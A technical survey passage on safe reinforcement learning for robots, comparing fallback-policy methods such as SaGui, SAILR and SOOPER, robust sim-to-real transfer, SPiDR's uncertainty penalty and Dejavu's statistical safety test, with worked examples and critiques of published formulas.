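Q^c(s, a) − Q^c(s, μ) > η,

where Q^c(s, μ) is the risk if the backup policy chooses the action, and η is a small tolerance. Suppose η = 0.05. On open ground, where the backup policy has a risk of 1%, SAILR blocks an action with a risk of 8%. In a dangerous spot, where the backup policy itself has a risk of 30%, it allows an action with a risk of 32%, because a handover would hardly help. A fixed limit of 10%, the kind of rule Recovery RL uses, would make the opposite choice both times.

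Small increases in risk can add up, however, because SAILR does not track their total. Wagener and colleagues show that, with accurate estimates, the overall risk is at most the backup policy's risk plus η/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and η = 0.05, the second term is 5, which makes the bound uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. To limit the added risk to 5 percentage points, η would have to be 0.0005. With η = 0, the combination is as safe as the backup policy.

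During training, a handover ends the learner's recorded episode with a reward of −1. This discourages handovers even when the backup policy would earn a good return, and it leads to a guarantee that SOOPER lacks. If the learner's return in this modified task is within ε of the best possible, removing the backup policy raises the bound on risk by at most ε. This condition is strict because returns can reach 100 when γ = 0.99, yet guaranteeing an increase of at most 5 percentage points requires a return within 0.05 of the optimum. Nobody can normally verify this for a neural network.

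The guarantee also requires that every state leave the learner at least one permitted action. In an experiment with the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, one version of SAILR used a simple height rule to decide when to hand over control. It had no violations during training, but the learner was consistently unsafe on its own, probably because some states left it no permitted action. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced learners that were safe on their own. All versions had far fewer training violations than the constrained methods Wagener and colleagues compared them with, and earned returns similar to CPO's.

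SAILR can also lose performance if the best policy would often trigger a handover. When γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 200 times the probability of a handover, so a probability of 1% could reduce the return by up to 2 units out of a possible 100. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's theory doesn't ensure that handovers become rare.

### Tests in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR and with CRPO and Primal-Dual, two constrained learning methods that have no safeguard during training. Primal-Dual uses a Lagrange multiplier, as SaGui does. For each task, all four methods started from the same prior policy.

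The main test covered five simulated tasks from Safety Gym, a race-car simulator and RWRL, a benchmark built around the difficulties of real-world control. The prior policies came from environments with different dynamics. Wendl and colleagues trained each method five times per task and estimated costs and returns from 128 episodes at a time. They reported the highest cost at any point in training, which shows a brief violation more clearly than a curve averaged over runs. They also used undiscounted costs, so that discounting could not hide a violation late in an episode.

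SOOPER stayed within the constraint in all five tasks, and no other method that did so achieved a clearly better return. In further tests, it stayed safe with a prior policy trained on 2 million recorded steps in a Safety Gym task, where it outperformed all three alternatives. It also stayed safe with a prior policy that controlled the pole task from small greyscale images.

The hardware test is the strongest evidence that the method can work outside a simulator. A remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second and delays in steering and position measurements. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five training runs, the car's return rose to about twice that of the prior policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. The test covers only one task with a small car, but SaGui's published experiments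 include no physical robot.

### What the second policy contributes

In all of these methods a second policy protects the robot, but it does different amounts of other work:

| Method | When the second policy takes over | How else it helps |
|---|---|---|
| SaGui, control-switch | after the first cost | explores for the rest of the episode; the student's training pulls it towards the guide |
| Grid alarm | when a collision may be near | not at all |
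| SAILR | when an action is clearly riskier than its own | not at all, unless it is also the learner's starting point |
| SOOPER | when the forecast total reaches d | sets the final reward in planning; starting point for the learner |

The last entry matters more than you would expect from SOOPER's switching rule alone. Wendl and colleagues trained a prior policy to reach a goal of size 0.3 in Safety Gym, then halved the goal's size. A learner that started as a copy of the prior policy mastered the new task. A learner that started from scratch, with the prior policy only as its fallback, did not master it within 200 episodes. A learner that started as a copy but had a simple braking policy as its fallback satisfied the constraint, but learned more slowly. In this task, a good fallback helped, but the learner also needed a good starting point.

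This is a form of the fine-tuning that Yang and colleagues rejected for SaGui. SOOPER avoids one of the dangers of fine-tuning by keeping an unchanged copy of the prior policy to take over. It also starts from an easier position because its prior policies had usually learned nearly the same task, whereas a copy of SaGui's guide would not have learned where to go. SOOPER's experiments largely avoid this problem, which SaGui addresses by also using the guide to explore and as a model for the student to imitate.

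Other recent methods have different requirements for the fallback. Wendl and colleagues describe two 2025 methods by Prajapat and co-authors that use model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short sequence of actions and replans after every step. One ensures that the robot can always return to a safe state. The other relies on a backup policy, and Wendl and colleagues group it with methods that protect the robot but do not guarantee that it will find the best policy. MASE, an algorithm from 2023, assumes an emergency stop that works in any state, which may suit a slow warehouse robot but not an aircraft.

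SaGui could use a predictive handover without a full model of the environment if it transferred the guide's cost critic along with the actor. The guide could then take over whenever the cost so far plus the critic's estimate of future cost reached d. Because the critic is trained on little data from the situations that an untrained student creates, the rule would still need an allowance for uncertainty like SOOPER's.

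## When the dynamics change between laboratory and target

SaGui's transfer theorem assumes that the robot moves the same way in the laboratory and in the target task. A change in mass or friction breaks this assumption. If friction slows a coasting robot with a fixed force F, a robot of mass m needs a distance of m v² / (2F) to stop from speed v. With 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, this distance triples. A guide might cut the motor half a metre before a hazard because the laboratory robot coasts for only 0.4 metres. The heavier robot on the slippery floor would coast for 1.2 metres and stop 0.7 metres past the hazard's edge.

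The state mapping Ξ doesn't help, because it only deletes readings, and no sensor reports mass or friction directly.

*Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2024) extends SaGui to this case by training guides to tolerate disturbances. A revised version with the same experiments, *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

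### A theorem for a set of possible environments

In this setting, the target task has an uncertainty set U instead of a single transition function. U contains every transition function the real environment might have, such as those for all masses and frictions between 0.5 and 1.5 times the laboratory's values. The designer does not know U while training the guide.

The theorem keeps SaGui's conditions on actions, thresholds and the state mapping, and adds that U is bounded, so there is a limit on how much two of its members can differ. Under these conditions, there is a radius δ with the following property:

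if a policy is safe in the source task under every P with ‖P − P_source‖ ≤ δ, then it is safe in the target task under every member of U.

The proof is short. Take any dynamics in U and average them over the states that Ξ merges, which gives a version P† that works on source states. Let δ be the largest distance between P_source and any such P†. Every P† then lies within the radius, so the policy is safe under it, and SaGui's original lemma carries this safety over to the target task. (The lemma also needs the two tasks to have matching costs, which the listed assumptions leave out.)

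δ may be so large that no useful policy, or no policy at all, meets the condition. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge in the revised version that a robustly safe policy may not exist. They add that such a policy is easy to find when some action has no cost, as in their navigation tasks, because the agent can always choose that action.

This holds for changes in mass and friction, since a robot at rest stays at rest whatever it weighs. But the condition covers every transition function within δ, including many that no mass or friction could produce. Suppose distance means the largest change in the probability of any outcome. If driving past a hazard leads to contact with probability 0.05 in the laboratory and 0.25 on the real floor, δ is at least 0.2. The permitted dynamics then include a world in which every action, even standing still, carries the robot into a hazard with probability 0.2.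 With γ = 0.99, the expected cost after the first step is at least

0.2 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 19.8,

far above the dynamic task's discounted threshold of 2.5.

The problem is worse if the current state and action fully determine the next state. A robot 1% heavier than the original then always reaches a slightly different next state, so the distance takes its maximum value of 1. A radius of 1 includes all possible dynamics, and no policy is safe under all of them if any state has a substantial cost. Zubia and colleagues do not specify which distance they use. A distance based on how far apart the next states lie would avoid this jump to 1.

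A more useful condition would require the guide to be safe only under each P† in U, not under all dynamics within δ. The original lemma then applies to each member of U separately. An engineer who knows the likely range of masses and frictions can sample that range in a simulator, but safety under dynamics between the sampled points would still need a separate argument.

### Training a guide under disturbances

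Zubia and colleagues keep SaGui's displacement bonus, which rewards the guide for moving, and compare three ways of making the guide robust:

- **Random action noise:** the robot carries out a mixture of the guide's action and a random one.
- **Adversarial action noise:** a second policy, trained to maximise cost, supplies the other part of the mixture.
- **Extra entropy:** the guide receives an additional reward for acting randomly.

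With a noise weight w, the mixture is

executed action = (1 − w) × guide's action + w × disturbance.

For example, with w = 0.29, if the guide outputs full throttle (1) and the adversary outputs full reverse (−1), the robot receives 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. If the guide outputs no throttle and the adversary outputs full throttle, the robot still receives 0.29. A guide that keeps very close to hazards will incur costs under such disturbances, so training should teach it to stay farther away.

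Action noise resembles a change in mass because a motor command has less effect on a heavier robot. At 1.5 times the mass, a throttle of 0.6 produces the acceleration that 0.4 would normally produce. But a change in mass persists, while random noise partly cancels out. Over 100 steps, a constant disturbance of 0.1 adds up to 10, while independent disturbances of +0.1 or −0.1 typically add up to about 1. An adversary can keep pushing in the same direction, so in principle it models a heavier robot or a more slippery floor better than random noise does.

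Earlier research links the size of a disturbance to the changes in dynamics a policy can tolerate, but only in particular settings. Zubia and colleagues have no formula that converts w into δ for their robots, so they test different weights.

### A changed switching rule

The 2024 version also lets the guide act only while the current cost is positive, then returns control to the student, whereas under SaGui's control-switch the guide keeps control for the rest of the episode after the first cost.

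This gives the student more practice, but an untrained student may return straight to the hazard. Suppose the guide needs one step to brake inside a hazard and another to back out, and the student then drives in again. If this cycle repeats, about 667 of every 1,000 steps would be unsafe. Under control-switch, the same encounter would have only 2 unsafe steps. The formula for the cost of control-switch no longer applies, because it assumes that the guide stays in control.

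The revised version instead has the guide act after any earlier cost, which is SaGui's original rule. Both versions report the same results, so it is unclear which rule produced them. Zubia and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could check.

### Sixty-four combinations of mass and friction

The experiments use a point robot in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. The first task has one hazard in the centre, the second has five hazards, and the third has eight hazards and eight vases. The obstacles in the second and third tasks change position every epoch. The thresholds are 5, 8 and 25, as in SaGui's experiments. Touching the surrounding walls also incurs a cost.

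Zubia and colleagues gave mass and friction eight values each, evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal, which makes an 8 × 8 grid. They first tested each guide alone in the source task under all 64 combinations. These are the guides' highest average costs anywhere on the grid after training with random action noise:

| Noise weight | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
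| 0.06 | 843.2 | 353.3 | 635.0 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.17 | 780.8 | 692.8 | 725.0 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |
| 0.35 | 134.5 | 271.6 | 833.6 |

A noise weight of 0.29 reduced the worst-case cost from 862.6 to 95.7 in the second task but increased it from 536.9 to 859.0 in the third. The worst-case cost did not fall steadily with more noise in any of the tasks.

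Even the large improvements usually left the guide unsafe. Only two guides stayed within the threshold on all 64 combinations in the grid, both in the first task, with noise weights of 0.23 and 0.29. No guide trained with adversarial noise or extra entropy did. In the second and third tasks, every guide exceeded the threshold even on average. The lowest average was 18.1 in the second task, where the threshold was 8, and 34.2 in the third, where it was 25.

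The results for each setting come from a single batch of guides, so Zubia and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the best noise weight, although they consider the measured cost of each individual guide reliable. They list one guide with zero action noise and another with a zero entropy bonus. Both should have had only the displacement bonus, but their worst-case costs were 805.1 and 147.4 in the first task, and 536.9 and 892.7 in the third. If the training was otherwise identical, chance alone can produce differences as large as most of those attributed to noise.

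### What a negative jump-start means

The second test measures how well each guide helps a student. SaGui's safety jump-start was a number of cost units, and larger was better. Zubia and colleagues redefine it as a relative change in cost, so lower is better:

J = E[ (c(τ) − c(τ′)) / c(τ′) ],  where c(τ) = max(d, total discounted cost of τ).

Here τ is an episode from the first epoch with the guide, and τ′ is one from an agent learning from scratch. A value of +100% means twice the cost of learning from scratch, and the paper describes −100% as a fully safe transfer.

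The printed formula can't reach −100%, because c(τ) is never below the threshold d. Suppose d = 8 and the agent learning from scratch has a cost of 400. Even if the guide prevents every cost, the result is (8 − 400)/400 = −98%. If that agent's cost is only 16, the best possible result is −50%.

The accompanying text refers to excess cost, which suggests a different definition, c(τ) = max(0, total cost − d). A safe episode then has zero excess cost, so its jump-start is exactly −100% whenever learning from scratch is unsafe. But if the episode from scratch is safe, the jump-start is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

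Averaging ratios can also make a helpful guide look harmful. Suppose the agent learning from scratch has a cost of 8 in half its episodes and 400 in the other half, while the agent with a guide always has a cost of 40. The average cost falls from 204 to 40. The printed formula gives

0.5 × (40 − 8)/8 + 0.5 × (40 − 400)/400 = 1.55,

or 155% worse than learning from scratch. Dividing the difference in average costs by the average cost from scratch would give −80%. It is unclear which calculation produced the published values, so large positive jump-starts need some caution.

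### Robust guides that transfer badly

Zubia and colleagues tested two kinds of student, one trained with SAC, whose actions are partly random, and a deterministic one. A deterministic student can get stuck by repeating the same action after every rescue, so they added strong random noise to its actions. The results for guides trained with a random noise weight of 0.29 were:

| | First task | Second task | Third task |
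|---|---|---|---|
| Guide alone: worst cost | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |
| SAC student: worst jump-start | +195.0% | +86.2% | +126.7% |
| SAC student: average jump-start | −18.8% | −63.7% | −41.1% |
| Deterministic student: worst jump-start | −62.8% | −55.8% | −15.6% |
| Deterministic student: average jump-start | −86.5% | −87.3% | −76.4% |

In the first task, the guide was safe on its own under every tested combination of mass and friction, but under one combination its SAC student started with almost three times the cost of learning from scratch. Across all three training methods and all three tasks, every guide made the SAC student start worse than learning from scratch under at least one tested combination. In 24 of the 42 cases, the start was more than 100% worse. On average across all combinations, the guide still helped in 39 of the 42 cases.

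Zubia and colleagues explain the mismatch by distinguishing safety from usefulness, because a guide that takes more risks may teach the student more than one that does nothing, and so lead to a lower total cost. This explains slow learning well, but it less obviously explains high costs in the first epoch, when the student has had little time to learn.

Alternatively, the guide may be poor at rescuing the student because it has had little practice inside hazards, especially with a heavier robot. If the guide takes over inside a hazard and stops, the robot incurs a cost at every remaining step. An untrained student might have crossed the hazard by chance in 50 steps, whereas a guide that froze there for 500 steps would incur ten times the cost. Neither version tests this explanation, but starting the guide inside hazards under each combination of mass and friction would.

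### A complete training run

Zubia and colleagues also followed students through 500 epochs in the second task, with 1.5 times the nominal mass and half the friction, the combination that appeared hardest for the average guide. One student had the guide trained with a noise weight of 0.29, another had a guide trained without noise, and a third agent learned from scratch.

With the robust guide, the safety jump-start was close to −100%, and the student's return was high almost from the beginning. The student with the ordinary guide took longer to reach similar behaviour. This comparison is the best evidence that robust training can help the complete method, but it included only one guide of each kind.

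The run also does not show the robust guide's worst case. Somewhere on the grid, the guide listed for this setting had a jump-start of +86.2% with a SAC student and −55.8% with a deterministic one, so a value close to −100% must come from a combination that suited the guide better. The plotted costs go up to 800 and the threshold is 8, so the curve is too coarse to show small violations.

### Penalising uncertainty in the simulator

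Zubia and colleagues assume that the designer doesn't know how the target's dynamics may vary. But engineers often know plausible ranges for a robot's mass, friction and motor strength, and many already use them for domain randomisation, training in simulators with randomly varied physical properties.

Domain randomisation usually limits only the average cost over these simulators. If the threshold is 5, a policy with a cost of 0 in half the simulators and 10 in the other half meets the constraint in training. But if the real floor resembles the second half, the policy's cost there is twice the threshold.

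As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove a bound that includes the error of the simulators:

real cost-return ≤ average simulated cost-return + γL/(1 − γ) × average prediction gap.

The gap is the distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. L is the most that the real cost-return can change per unit of distance between two states. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1 per metre, a gap of one millimetre adds about 0.1 to the bound and a gap of one centimetre adds about 1. Either addition fits within a discounted threshold of 2.5, but the second exceeds a threshold of 0.5. L may be very large if cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard.

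The real gap is unknown before deployment, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement between simulators. At each training step, several simulators with different physical properties predict the next state. The algorithm adds up the variances of their predictions and uses

training cost = actual cost + λ × total variance.

Suppose a robot is about to turn at speed. If some simulators predict a clean turn and others a skid, the variance is high, and the resulting penalty teaches the policy to slow down. At low speed the predictions are similar, so the penalty is small. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations where the unknown friction matters, rather than having to handle all of them well.

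As and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, any solution to the modified problem is safe in the real environment. Their theoretical penalty is larger than the bound requires because it includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ) that summing the discounted costs over all steps already supplies. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 times as large as necessary, which is safe but could make the robot too cautious.

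The practical penalty can also be too small. If none of the simulators includes loose gravel, they may all make the same wrong prediction on a gravel path. The penalty also shrinks too quickly as predictions get closer, because variance scales with the square of distance. If λ gives the right penalty when predictions differ by ten centimetres, it gives only a tenth of the necessary penalty when they differ by one centimetre. The guarantee therefore depends on a bounded mismatch and a suitable λ, which engineers have to choose without data from the real robot.

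#### Results on real robots

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. They trained the policies entirely in simulation, then ran five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. SPiDR met the safety constraint on both robots. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but clearly violated it in reality.

The extra caution did not necessarily reduce performance. On the car, SPiDR earned a higher return than domain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of return when they moved from simulation to the real robot. SPiDR completed every trial without falling, while a third method, RAMU, followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

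SPiDR trains a policy for a known task, so it has no separate guide and student. A designer could still combine it with SaGui by adding SPiDR's penalty to the cost during guide training and keeping the displacement bonus as the reward. This would make the guide cautious where the dynamics are uncertain, but the student could lead the guide into situations the guide had learned to avoid.

### Other ways to cross the gap

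A simpler response is to leave a physical margin around obstacles. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) measured how a drone's safety changed when its policy moved from the training simulator to a more detailed one. Over 100 flights, the average deepest intrusion into an obstacle's boundary rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the largest was 97.1 millimetres. Enlarging the obstacles by about ten centimetres in training would have covered even the largest intrusion. On a real drone, the policy then flew a tenth of the test cases without any intrusion.

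The range of starting states also affects transfer. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) trains a policy on increasingly difficult situations and checks statistically in which region it stays safe. On a real pole-balancing cart and a real drone, policies from the last training stage, which had larger safe regions, transferred better than those from the first. SaGui's guide likewise needs to stay safe when starting from the states where students hand over control.

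Another approach is to adapt to the real dynamics after deployment. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes the dynamics by a short list of numbers, estimates them from real data, and gives the bound

expected cost ≤ d + L × expected estimation error.

If d = 2.5, L = 10 and the error is 0.1, the bound is 3.5, so a designer who needs a limit of 2.5 would have to train with a limit of 1.5. More real data reduces the error and therefore the margin needed. The proof also assumes that the policy was safe in training under all relevant dynamics, including the real ones.

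*Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) pretrained a dynamics model in simulation and then updated it on a full-size autonomous race car. Pretraining made adaptation faster and safer, but early runs could fail when there was too little real data, and the car could still exceed its safety limits. The real-world test covered only one track and surface.

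#### Testing a policy before it acts

All of these methods must predict how a policy will behave in the real environment. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) instead test each new policy on real data from a policy that is already safe. They point out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to its training procedure and depends on assumptions about the simulators, so it doesn't certify a particular policy in a particular environment.

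The Dejavu method multiplies each recorded cost by the importance ratios of all the actions that led to it. If the safe policy accelerates with probability 0.2 and the new one with probability 0.4, one acceleration doubles the weight of later costs and two in a row quadruple it. The average weighted cost then equals the new policy's expected cost in the real environment, even though the new policy has never acted there.

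Dejavu turns this average into an upper confidence bound by means of imaginary bets. For each possible average cost m, scaled to between 0 and 1, it starts with a capital of 1 and updates it after each recorded episode:

new capital = old capital × (1 + stake × (m − observed cost)).

If the true average is m, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an engineer can reject m at that error level when it does. The resulting bound on the average remains valid however often the engineer checks it, so data collection can stop as soon as the bound is below the safety threshold.

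A poor simulator doesn't invalidate this test, but it may produce policies that need more data to pass or never pass. For a sequence of policies, Tangri and Calliess divide the total error probability among the tests. In the simplest scheme, if the total is 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. They tested Dejavu on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators, and the results supported the theory.

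In a SaGui setting, the guide could supply the safe data, and Dejavu could determine when the student may act without the guide. The guide would first have to pass a test in the target task, and it must also sometimes choose the actions the student prefers.

The test needs more data when episodes are long, because each episode's weight is a product over all its actions. If the student is only 2% more likely than the guide to choose each of 1,000 recorded actions, the final weight is about 400 million. Dejavu therefore caps the weights, but if the cap takes effect, the estimated cost is too low. Its guarantee assumes that the cap never takes effect, and an engineer can check this by measuring how much weight the cap removes. SaGui's pull towards the guide also helps, because it keeps the new policy close to the safe one.

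Even with a low cap on the weights, many episodes are needed. With γ = 0.99, a maximum weight of 10 and a discounted threshold of 2.5, the weighted cost of an episode can be as high as about 1,000. Rescaling this cost to between 0 and 1 reduces the threshold to 0.0025, so each episode without any cost increases the capital by at most about 0.25%. The capital takes about 1,200 such episodes to reach 20, or 1.2 million steps if each episode has 1,000 steps.
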